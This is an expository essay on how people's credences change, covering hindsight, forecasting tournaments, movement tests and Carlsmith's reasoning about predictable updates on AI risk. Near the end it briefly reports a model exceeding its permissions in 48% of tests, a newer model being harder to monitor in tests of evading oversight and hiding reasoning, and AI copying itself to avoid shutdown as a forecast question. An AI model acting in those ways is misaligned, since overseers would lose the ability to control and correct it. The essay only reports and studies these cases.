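Hindsight bias depends on learning what happened, but people can also misremember an opinion merely because they have since changed it. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked American students to rate on a nine-point scale their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Their first experiment used 128 students with clear views, 72 who believed it and 56 who did not. Seven to 11 weeks later, each student read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words on the research, either supporting or opposing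 the student's view. The students then reported their current belief and tried to recall their original rating.

Students who read a text that argued against their view were more likely to change their minds, and they tended to remember their old opinion as closer to their new one than it had been. This was true in both of the study's experiments, regardless of how well the students had understood the text.

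Earlier research had found the same thing for attitudes. Wolfe and Williams describe a 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, who put high school students into discussion groups with others who shared their view on bussing pupils to integrate schools. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued for the other side. The students tended to shift towards that person's position, and then remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to the ones they had reported. The psychologist Michael Ross later suggested that people work out what they used to think by starting from what they think now and asking whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume they haven't, they will conclude that they used to think what they think now.

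A person who seems to remember always having believed something should be careful about treating that memory as independent support for the belief. She may have reconstructed the memory from what she believes now, in which case it adds no support. A dated note does not have this problem, because it was written at the time.

People can also keep a belief when they should give it up. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross published experiments in which people read case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then told them that the histories were fictitious, but many still believed in the connection, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance. Unlike Brown, who could not tell that her belief came from a bad textbook, these people knew exactly which evidence had been discredited. One explanation is that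 they had already thought of reasons why the connection should hold, and still found those reasons convincing. The reasons may have had some merit, but people had not looked for reasons against the connection.

Someone who accepts a conclusion because of an invented story may later remember only the conclusion. This can make the conclusion harder to correct, because she no longer knows that she based it on the story.

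### Predicting other people's opinions and one's own

Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) found in *The Belief in a Favorable Future* that people expect others to come round to their views. For example, supporters of President Trump were more likely to expect future people to support him than to oppose him. Their six studies covered political views, scientific beliefs, and tastes in entertainment and products. The effect appeared in several cultures and was strongest when people considered their views objective. It was larger than the better-known tendency to overestimate how many people already share one's views. A field experiment on political donations, with a sample of 660,542, showed that this expectation can affect behaviour.

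For factual questions, this expectation can be reasonable. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 in some claim and her brother has 0.4. They agree that a coming test will be positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result would raise his credence to about 0.73, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.14. She thinks there is a 62% chance of a positive result, so her expectation of his later credence is

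0.62 × 0.73 + 0.38 × 0.14 ≈ 0.51

She therefore expects him to move towards her. By the same reasoning, he expects her credence to fall from 0.7 to about 0.6. Each expects the other to move closer but expects no change, on average, in their own credence. Neither can use this prediction as further support for their credence, because the prediction already depends on that credence. This reasoning also doesn't explain why people expect others to adopt their taste in films.

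The best-known study of how people predict their future selves is *The end of history illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past decade, some predicted how much they would change in the next, and some did both. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. The researchers also found that people would overpay for future opportunities to enjoy things they currently liked.

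Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relies on people's memories of themselves and that data on actual change would be more convincing. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions of modest change could be about right. Students in the spanking study made the opposite error, underestimating how much their beliefs had changed, but what holds for beliefs about research on discipline may not hold for personality. The survey also did not ask about credences, so it is weak evidence that people underestimate how much their credences will change.

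### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A person can calculate how much she should expect her credences to change. Someone who will conditionalize expects no change on average, but she may still expect her credence to move a lot. The doctor waiting for a test result has an expected future credence of 0.30, but she is certain to end up at either 0.66 or 0.05.

Augenblick and Rabin prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019 draft of a paper published in 2021) that, for someone who conditionalizes, the expected movement in her credences equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes from each credence to the next. The uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. So if she keeps changing her mind substantially, she should on average be getting closer to certainty.

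The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a credence changes from p to q. The movement is (q − p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives

(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the change, p is known but q is not. Credences form a martingale, so the expected value of q is p, and the expected value of p − q is zero. The whole expression therefore has an expected value of zero, whatever p is. The same is true of every later step, so the totals over any number of steps must also be equal on average. If the person will eventually learn the truth, her uncertainty will end at zero, so her total expected movement is p(1 − p), where p is her starting credence.

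In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician is three weeks from an election and will win unless he makes a gaffe before then. He has a 50% chance of making one each week. An observer's credence that he will win starts at 0.5³ = 0.125, doubles after each week without a gaffe, and drops to zero if he makes one.

| What happens | Chance | Credences | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffe in week 1 | 0.5 | 0.125, 0, 0, 0 | 0.016 |
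| Gaffe in week 2 | 0.25 | 0.125, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.078 |
| Gaffe in week 3 | 0.125 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.328 |
| No gaffe | 0.125 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.328 |

In the last row, for example, the movement is 0.125² + 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.328. The expected movement, which is the average across rows weighted by their chances, is about 0.109. This equals the starting uncertainty of 0.125 × 0.875. The movement in a single row can be three times the expected figure or a seventh of it, even though the observer never makes a mistake.

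We have to square the changes in credence so that tiny ones count for very little. If we added up their sizes without squaring them, a perfectly rational person could have almost any total, because her credence might go up and down in many tiny steps.

When average movement exceeds the average fall in uncertainty, the person's credences tend to drift back towards 0.5 more than they should. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreacting to new evidence or giving too little weight to what one already knew can cause this. Underreacting to new evidence or reading it as confirmation of what one already thinks usually has the opposite effect.

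### What real forecasts show

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers in a forecasting tournament, who made 593,218 probability estimates about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Errors in how people report their credences would also add movement, but they could explain the whole excess only if their standard deviation were about 13 percentage points for credences near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large.

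Excess movement seems to be a fairly stable personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between an individual's excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. Among all forecasters it was only 0.23, probably because many of them made few forecasts.

Markets did better. In a betting exchange's prices for more than 286,000 sporting events, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 4.6%. The excess was only 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. The chances of winning computed by a baseball website moved about 7% too little.

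People did far worse when predicting their own wages. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied a version of the test for expected amounts to data from a nationally representative survey. Average movement was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty, and simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this. People also revised their expectations more when an offer was higher than they expected.

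In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who reads the news every day may therefore change her mind too much over minor stories and too little when something important happens.

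### Whether good forecasters revise in small steps

If forecasts move too much on average, the best forecasters might be those who revise least. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast in the same tournament over four years, on a total of 481 questions. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time. The researchers measured how people revised on a random half of their questions and how accurate they were on the other half, so that the same forecasts weren't used to judge both.

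They used Brier scores, which here add the squared errors for a claim and its negation. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. They then split people at the median, by how large their revisions were and by how often they made them.

| Usual revisions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
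| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Making small revisions and revising often were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better forecasts from the start, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no better than others but improved as they took in new information. The "superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, later made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points on average.

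But making smaller revisions would not have helped. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts got worse by as much as 4%. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by about 0.3%. Small revisions were mostly a sign that someone's earlier forecast had been good.

This simulation suggests slight underreaction, while the movement test, which Atanasov and colleagues also used, showed too much movement on average. Only the people who made small revisions moved by about the right amount. Both findings could be explained if people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but neither study of the tournament establishes that they do.

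The organizers also ran an experiment in which they randomly gave about half the participants an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and updating. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% and made revisions 12% smaller, although it included no advice to make small ones. Atanasov and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold where single events matter a great deal, as in clinical trials or sport. For example, a forecaster who moved only 11 points after a decisive drug trial would probably be making a mistake.

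### What one person's record can show

Someone who has written down her credences can apply the movement test to herself, but she will rarely learn much from a single question. Suppose she starts at 0.5 on a question that will eventually be settled. Her expected movement is 0.25. Since movement is never negative, it can reach 5, twenty times the average, at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the same 5% bound holds for a threshold of about 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the lowest threshold for which it holds is near 1.31. A change of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the total, so even at 1.31 she would need about 130 such changes before her record became suspicious by this standard.

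It is even harder to show that she has moved too little. Suppose a politician will win an election if and only if he avoids a gaffe until then. He has a tiny chance of a gaffe each day and a 50% chance of avoiding one throughout. If he avoids one, a rational observer's credence in his victory will rise steadily from 0.5 to 1. In 100 equal steps, the movement would be 0.0025, a hundredth of what the observer expected, yet this had a 50% chance of happening. A long series of small changes in one direction on a single question therefore does not show that someone is irrational.

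Records on many independent questions are more informative. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using an ordinary statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. Someone who starts each question at 0.5 would need about 12 settled questions to reach that. The credences also have to come from notes made at the time. Credences reconstructed afterwards will probably be too close to the outcome because of hindsight bias, which would hide some of the movement.

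A person can pass the test and still be badly wrong. She might respond coherently to evidence she has misunderstood, or miss important news. The test also can't detect mistakes in changes that start from exactly 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Someone who went from 0.5 to 0.75 on every question would pass, even though she could have predicted each change.

She can check whether her credences are accurate by counting how many of the claims to which she gave 0.8 turned out to be true. If about 80% did, she is well calibrated at that level. But the movement test can detect a problem that calibration misses. Suppose a forecaster gets a daily report on which of two equally matched candidates will win. Each report is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, but every evening she remembers only that day's. Her credence in the first candidate is always 0.75 or 0.25, and it is well calibrated.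 It also fits the evidence she still has, as Hedden's time-slice rule requires. But it keeps switching between the two figures. Each switch adds 0.25 to her movement without reducing her uncertainty, because she has forgotten the earlier reports, which together would soon have made her almost certain.

She can also use her calibration record to estimate the correction in Briggs's Distorted Reflection, if it contains enough forecasts of the same kind. Suppose she gave a credence of 0.9 to each of ten independent claims and eight were true. That is weak evidence of overconfidence, because even if each claim had a 90% chance of being true, eight or fewer would be true about 26% of the time. With 50 such claims, 40 or fewer would be true only about 2% of the time. So if 40 of 50 were true, she would have good reason to expect her next 0.9 on a similar question to be too high, by perhaps 0.1.

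## What Reflection implies for expected changes of mind about AI risk

Nobody can build a calibration record for a catastrophe that would happen at most once, but people can compare how worried they are about it now with how worried they expect to become. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this comparison for existential catastrophes, which kill everyone or otherwise destroy humanity's long-term potential, in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He discusses only those caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue objectives their makers did not intend.

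The essay starts from a pattern Carlsmith had noticed in other people and in himself. A company releases a more capable model, and people who had called the risk small try it and become much more worried. This makes sense if the progress surprised them, or if they also learned something else, such as that experts are resigning in protest. But many of them had expected AI to improve about this fast. Carlsmith had too, and was still shaken when he first used the new chatbots. If people can tell in advance that the next model will alarm them, Reflection seems to require them to be alarmed already.

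### Predicting one's reaction to GPT-6

When Carlsmith wrote the essay, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4, and GPT-6 was hypothetical. He imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. Her credence in catastrophe is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall credence should therefore be

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42

She will probably become more worried when GPT-6 comes out, but this is no reason to raise her credence above 42% now. There is an 80% chance that it will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

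Carlsmith is interested in the mistake of not imagining GPT-6 vividly enough. Suppose the same woman says that her credence in catastrophe is 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then she meets the real system, gets scared, and moves to 50%. Learning that GPT-6 was scary smart should have raised her credence only to 20%.

A bookmaker could profit from this. Before the release, she agrees to sell him a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart. The ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. (Carlsmith asks us to assume that somebody could still pay.) She expects to value the ticket at $20 by then, so $30 seems a good price. But if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will value it at $50, and he can sell it back to her at that price for a $20 profit. To guarantee a profit, he can add a side bet at her own odds, in which he loses $4 if GPT-6 is scary smart and wins $16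 if it isn't, so that he makes $16 either way.

If she doesn't foresee her fright, she satisfies Reflection today but violates conditionalization later. If she does foresee it, she violates Reflection today, because her expected future credence is 42% and her present credence is 18%. She must then either expect her later credence to be 24 points too high on average or change one of the two figures.

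Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity, because it may be able to break into well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A person who began with Carlsmith's 50% and 10%, and who considers Astra scary smart, should now be at about 50%, unless she has since learned other relevant things. If she began with 20% and 10% instead, she should be at about 20%.

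However, "scary smart" is vague enough that either of them could decide afterwards that Astra doesn't qualify. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* responds to Carlsmith's essay by listing predictions for the next year or so and how to change course if they turn out wrong. Such a list makes it harder to redefine the test after seeing the result.

### How much more worried one can expect to become

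According to Carlsmith, a person should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that her credence in something will ever grow x-fold.

To see why, take someone whose credence in catastrophe is 1%. Suppose she agrees to write down her credence on the first day it reaches 10% or, if it never does, on some distant final day. If she will conditionalize, the expected value of the number she writes down is still 1%. She can't change the average by choosing when to stop, just as a gambler can't make fair bets profitable by choosing when to go home. Let q be the chance that she ever reaches 10%. In those cases she writes down at least 0.10, and in all others at least 0, so

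0.01 ≥ q × 0.10

and q is at most 0.10. In general, if her present credence is c, then c ≥ q × xc, so q can't exceed 1/x.

| Later credence | Greatest chance of ever reaching it from 1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |

These are upper limits, and most people should be some way below them. She can give herself a 10% chance of reaching a credence of 10% only if she expects her credence to fall to zero otherwise. If she expects it to settle at 0.5% otherwise, the chance can be only about 5%.

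The limit is a problem for people who say they will worry once they see a particular sign. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a sceptic puts the risk below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument for it. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that one will do so within ten years, and that this would raise his credence above 1%. Then his credence should already be above 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The same reasoning applies to someone waiting for experts to become worried. It also applies to pessimists, since someone 99.99% certain of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever drop to 99%.

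Someone with a very small credence in a risk should think it very unlikely that she will later come to worry about it. Carlsmith uses the example of a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If she then sees GPT-6 and feels that the risk is at least 1%, being surprised by its abilities doesn't do much to justify the change, unless she had considered such abilities extremely unlikely. If she had thought them more likely than not, seeing them should less than double her credence.

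### Changes whose direction is predictable

People can still know which way their credence will probably move. Carlsmith's simplest example is someone who is 99% confident that Trump won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. She is 99% sure that her credence will rise slightly, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

The limit on growth also means that the more predictable a rise is, the smaller it has to be, because a rise with probability q can multiply a person's credence by at most 1/q. The newspaper reader is 99% sure of a rise, and her credence grows by a factor of only about 1.01. If a woman's credence is 1% and she is 80% sure that the next model will make her more worried, she can't expect every such rise to take her above 1.25%.

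Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with an example that comes closer to AI risk. You are in a boat on a river and are 80% confident that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after a mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your credence that you will die is 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, in which case your credence will rise to 10%. So you will probably become more worried about something you think probably won't happen.

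Such lopsided changes, with a high chance of a small move one way and a low chance of a large move the other, are common in good forecasting. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, finds them typical of questions about whether something will happen by a certain date.

Worry can also fall predictably. One reader of Carlsmith's essay considered a person who expects a fixed chance of catastrophe every year until some date. Suppose a woman thinks that, if the catastrophe hasn't happened yet, there is a 1% chance of it in each of the next 25 years and none after that. Her credence that it will happen starts at 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. It will be 14% after ten safe years and 5% after twenty.

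Her 22% is the weighted average of 14%, if the first ten years are safe, and 100%, if they aren't. But she will never hold the credence of 100% if the catastrophe kills her, a complication that doesn't arise with football or elections. On this view of the risk, she can be certain that if she is alive later, she will be less worried than she is today, but this gives her no reason to worry less now.

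### Which direction a sceptic should predict

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect to become more confident in what they now believe. A scientist who doesn't believe in God has a tiny credence that God will appear to her in a tower of flames. Each day this doesn't happen should make her very slightly more confident in atheism, so she should expect to die less religious than she is now. Similarly, people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should tend to expect to become less worried, perhaps because of better methods of inspecting AI systems or a slowdown in AI progress. Carlsmith realized that his own low estimate had implied he should expect something like this, and that he hadn't.

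A theorem in *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) supports part of this. It compares Alice, who is unsure whether a claim is true and will conditionalize on the evidence, with Carroll, who knows that the claim is true. Before the evidence arrives, Carroll always thinks it more likely than Alice does that Alice will end up with a high credence in the claim. So, on average, evidence leads people towards the truth.

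But the most likely change can be in the opposite direction from the average change. The woman at 42% thinks that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe. Her expected credence after seeing GPT-6 is about 38% if AI won't cause one, and about 48% if it will. So, on the supposition that it won't, she is right to expect her credence to fall by about 4 points on average. Even on that supposition, though, there is a 69% chance that GPT-6 will be scary smart and will raise her credence to 50%.

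The river example works only because the boat's passenger can't tell from a distance how big the waterfall is. If she could hear it a mile away, she might be reassured before she passed the point where the sign would be. Carlsmith thinks that some signs of danger from AI will be visible in advance and others may not be, and he leaves open which will come first. He is impatient with people who use this uncertainty to treat evidence inconsistently. In 2018 he heard someone say that they would accept observations as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. If seeing a deceptive model would make you more worried, looking carefully for one and not finding it has to make you at least a little less worried.

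People with the same credence today can reasonably expect their credences to move in opposite directions. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the risk above 10% within the next decade but considers present models low-risk. He worries about a later superintelligence that could emerge when AI systems improve themselves. Someone with a view like this would be little reassured by another safe year with ordinary models, and would worry more at signs that such a superintelligence was coming. The woman who expects a constant 1% a year would be reassured by the same safe year.

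### Going back and forth

Many people report that their worry about AI risk rises and falls rather than following a steady trend. Carlsmith describes days when he can't see how things could go well, and others when the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific. Rational credences can also rise and fall, but they can't keep moving back and forth between the same two levels.

A reader of the essay calculated how unlikely such a pattern should be. Suppose your credence is 20% and you expect it to rise to 30%, fall back to 20%, and keep doing this until it has gone up and down ten times. By the limit on growth, each rise has at most a 20/30 = 2/3 chance of happening. Each fall takes your credence in safety from 70% to 80%, so it has at most a 70/80 = 7/8 chance. The chance of all ten swings is therefore at most

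(2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0046

or less than half a percent, however long you wait.

This check can detect a problem that Augenblick and Rabin's movement test would miss. Each of the twenty changes adds only 0.01 to the total movement, for a sum of 0.20. That is unremarkable, because someone who starts at 20% and will eventually learn the truth should expect a total of 0.16. But the figure of half a percent applies only to two levels chosen in advance. Someone who searches her old notes for the most suspicious pair of levels will find repeated swings more often than that.

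Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that small changes of mind should be common. Someone who starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until she is certain will make 0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500 moves on average, or almost five a week if they are spread evenly over ten years. A commenter objected that the number depends on how the evidence arrives. If the 50% chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over ten years and nothing gives any warning, her credence will typically fall by about a tenth of a point a week, and she might never make a one-point move unless the catastrophe happened. The two later agreed that both patterns are possible for a rational person, although Kwa thinks the first is more realistic for people who follow AI closely. Neither recommends aiming for a particular number of changes.

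Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to keep only some of their evidence in mind at a time. Someone might think of the arguments for worry on Monday and the arguments against it on Thursday. She is then in much the same position as the forecaster who remembered only that day's report. Neither day's estimate is based on everything she knows. Averaging the two may be an improvement, but writing out both sets of arguments and considering them together would be better.

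### Whether to trust later fear

The argument so far assumes that the later credence will be a good one. Someone who expects a future model to frighten her can avoid the conclusion that she should worry now by saying that her fear will be excessive. Whether that reply is reasonable depends on whether she will have true evidence and respond to it well, as with other later opinions.

Carlsmith compares two cases. A man with a fear of flying knows that once he is on the plane, he will think a crash much more likely than he does now. He shouldn't raise his estimate today, because boarding won't teach him anything about the plane. But young men who go to war dreaming of glory often know in the abstract that the trenches will be horrible. They fully grasp this only when they get there, and their later view is the better one.

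Carlsmith calls the choice between these comparisons a judgment call, but he generally trusts his future self more about AI, because that self will have seen how the technology developed. He also thinks being close to a thing helps people grasp what they previously knew only in words. For example, a journalist may have accurate casualty figures, but Carlsmith would trust a soldier at the front to know what a casualty means.

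The first reason is good. The second is weaker than it looks, because the soldier knows better than the journalist how bad a death is, but not how many deaths there will be. It would still be sensible to ask the journalist for the number. Carlsmith is asking how likely a catastrophe is, and he can't answer that from a vivid sense of how terrible it would be, just as the man on the plane can't judge the chance of a crash from his vivid sense of what one would be like.

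Vividness can still help indirectly, by leading people to draw conclusions they had neglected. Someone may have agreed for years that AI will be better than people at science, strategy and persuasion without asking how anyone would keep control of it. Using a very capable model may prompt her to ask. But she can work through the question today, and if she still finds the risk small, she has some reason to discount a later fear that comes with no new facts or arguments.

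There are also reasons to expect too much fear. A product launch is often a weak signal of long-term danger, and Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals. People can also pick up fear from each other. In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) observed that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it. He expected this to affect his thinking in ways that were unrelated to the truth and hard to correct.

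A person who expects her later fear to be partly justified can defer to it in part. Suppose the woman expects to reach 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart, but thinks that 10 of those points will be panic. In the terms of Briggs's formula, D is 0.10, and her credence in catastrophe on that supposition should be 40%. Her present credence should then be

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.34

This is well above the 18% she started with. To stay at 18%, she would have to believe that panic caused the entire jump from 20% to 50%.

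### Whether to trust later calm

People may also find that they are less afraid than they expected. Carlsmith insists on treating this the same way, because it would be unfair to defer to a future self who is more scared but dismiss one who is less scared as biased. If he later looks at a very advanced system and it doesn't seem so dangerous, he wants to count that as evidence that he is missing something now.

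But calm can also come from habit. Carlsmith notes that people get used to new technology fast. Someone might have thought in 2015 that a machine able to pass a difficult programming interview would be frightening. When one arrives, her daily life is much the same, and the machine no longer seems like the thing she feared. Sometimes she will be calmer because she has learned something, as people did when computers beat them at chess but turned out to be bad at most other things. To tell the difference, she can ask what she has learned about the machine that she didn't expect in 2015.

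Evidence of safety may itself mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra never did. But Fried reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, though it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

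A good test result should be less reassuring the more likely a dangerous model would be to get the same result. Suppose a woman has a credence of 20% that a model is dangerous, and she is sure that a safe model would pass the test. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass should lower her credence to about 2%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, her credence should fall only to about 17%. Someone who expects a pass to calm her should consider which of these pass rates is closer to the truth before she relies on her future calm.

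### Carlsmith's estimate of 2021

Carlsmith also had to deal with his own past estimate. His 2021 report divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a credence, assuming the earlier ones are true. The report concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.

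| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Credence, given the claims above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It will become possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
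| This will end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In the 2023 essay, he explains that he soon realized it was too low. He had put the chance that such systems would become possible at 65%, and the catastrophe could happen only if they did, so its chance once they were possible was 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. His figures therefore implied that when he encountered machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, he would on average be 92% confident that there would be no catastrophe, but he expected to be much less confident than that.

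By May 2022 he had noted in the report that his estimate was now above 10%. If he still gave such systems a 65% chance of becoming possible, the new estimate implied a risk of at least 15% if they did.

The report had warned that this could happen if people set their credences in the later claims of a long argument too low, because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have turned out true. Small errors of this kind add up quickly. If the 40%, 65% and 40% in the middle of the table had been 50%, 75% and 50%, the final figure would have been about 9%. People may also be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, which lowers the result further as the number of claims grows. But the report notes that merging the claims has the opposite risk, because it may hide how many things have to go wrong.

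The size of Carlsmith's change is not much evidence of a mistake. By his own rule, a credence can have up to a 50% chance of doubling, so an ideal reasoner might well have done the same. His description of the change is better evidence of one, because he doesn't say that he learned anything new about AI in the weeks after he published the report. He noticed what his own figures implied and found that he didn't believe it, which is more like correcting an error than responding to new evidence. Reflection helped by letting him check his estimate against a second one, based on how he expected to react to the finished systems.

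Carlsmith allows that he may also have received enough worrying evidence by 2022 to justify the change. But he thinks it best "to just say oops" and try to be more accurate. He worries that people will misuse the limit on growth to stay close to their earlier estimates. Suppose a man once put the risk at 0.1% and now, having thought about it properly, considers 10% reasonable. To reach 10% by conditionalizing, he would need evidence about 110 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. He may be unable to name any evidence that strong and may be tempted to settle for 1% as a result.

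That would misunderstand the limit, which concerns what he should now expect of his later credences. It doesn't oblige him to keep an earlier figure that he may have just guessed. Since no new evidence explains the change, at least one of the two figures was wrong, and it could just as well be the old one. He should still find out why he used to be so confident, in case he has forgotten a good argument. If he remembers the argument and now thinks it is bad, he has no further reason to defer to the old 0.1%. Carlsmith suspects that in practice, people hold back from changing their minds more out of embarrassment and loyalty to their side than out of respect for their earlier reasoning.

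### How seriously to take the numbers

The essay applies exact arithmetic to imprecise credences. Carlsmith illustrates the danger with a conversation in which somebody demands the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person reluctantly says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes her answer to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner objects that she should have given less than a one in a billion chance to making that change. The objection is silly because she was making up a very small number, and never had detailed expectations about potatoes or about what she might say next.

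Carlsmith thinks debates about AI risk are different enough from this for rough numbers to be useful. But the same problem can arise in them, especially with tiny probabilities. A change from 0.01% to 0.1% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and few people can feel the difference. Yet because it is a tenfold rise, under the limit on growth it had at most a 10% chance of happening. The limit for a move from 10% to 50% is less strict, at 20%, although most people would consider that a far greater change of mind.

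Another error is to apply the principle too eagerly. Someone whose candidate keeps rising in the polls might be 95% confident of a win and decide to go straight to 100% to avoid any more predictable changes. She would then be ruling out a loss, and her expected future credence was never 100%.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Even if that is true, the limits in Carlsmith's essay still apply, because they compare a person's credence only with her own expectations and not with the true odds. They constrain someone less if she refuses to give a number. Thorstad now considers even one in five million too high, and also doubts that trying to estimate AI risk is methodologically sound at present. Carlsmith suspects that the doubt about method is their more important disagreement. A person who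 shares that doubt can't check whether her credence might grow tenfold. She can still ask whether she would be surprised to be seriously worried in five years, and if she wouldn't be, she will struggle to explain why she dismisses the risk today.

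## How forecasts of AI risk and AI progress have moved

Few people write down in advance what would make them more or less worried about AI. In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks doing so for the Forecasting Research Institute, an organization that studies how well people predict events. The institute chose them because they disagreed. Eleven were specialists concerned about AI, and the other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters from earlier tournaments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

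The participants estimated how likely AI, whether misaligned or not, was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the median credence fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. Even the small changes often had little to do with the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk was getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

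### Calculating how far people expect to move

The institute's main aim was to find events that might happen by 2030 and would change people's minds. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, the participants estimated the chance that the event would happen, and their credence in catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the credence each person should have if it didn't:

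credence if no = (present credence − chance of yes × credence if yes) / (1 − chance of yes)

In one example, a woman's credence in catastrophe is 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her credence to 28%. If it doesn't, her credence should fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

This formula makes the average of the two later credences equal to the present one. Participants would therefore look coherent in the results even if they privately expected to be more worried by 2030 whatever happened. The study can show how much people expected particular events to change their credences, but not whether they violated Reflection.

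The researchers measured how informative a question was by its "value of information". A change in credence from p to q counts as

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

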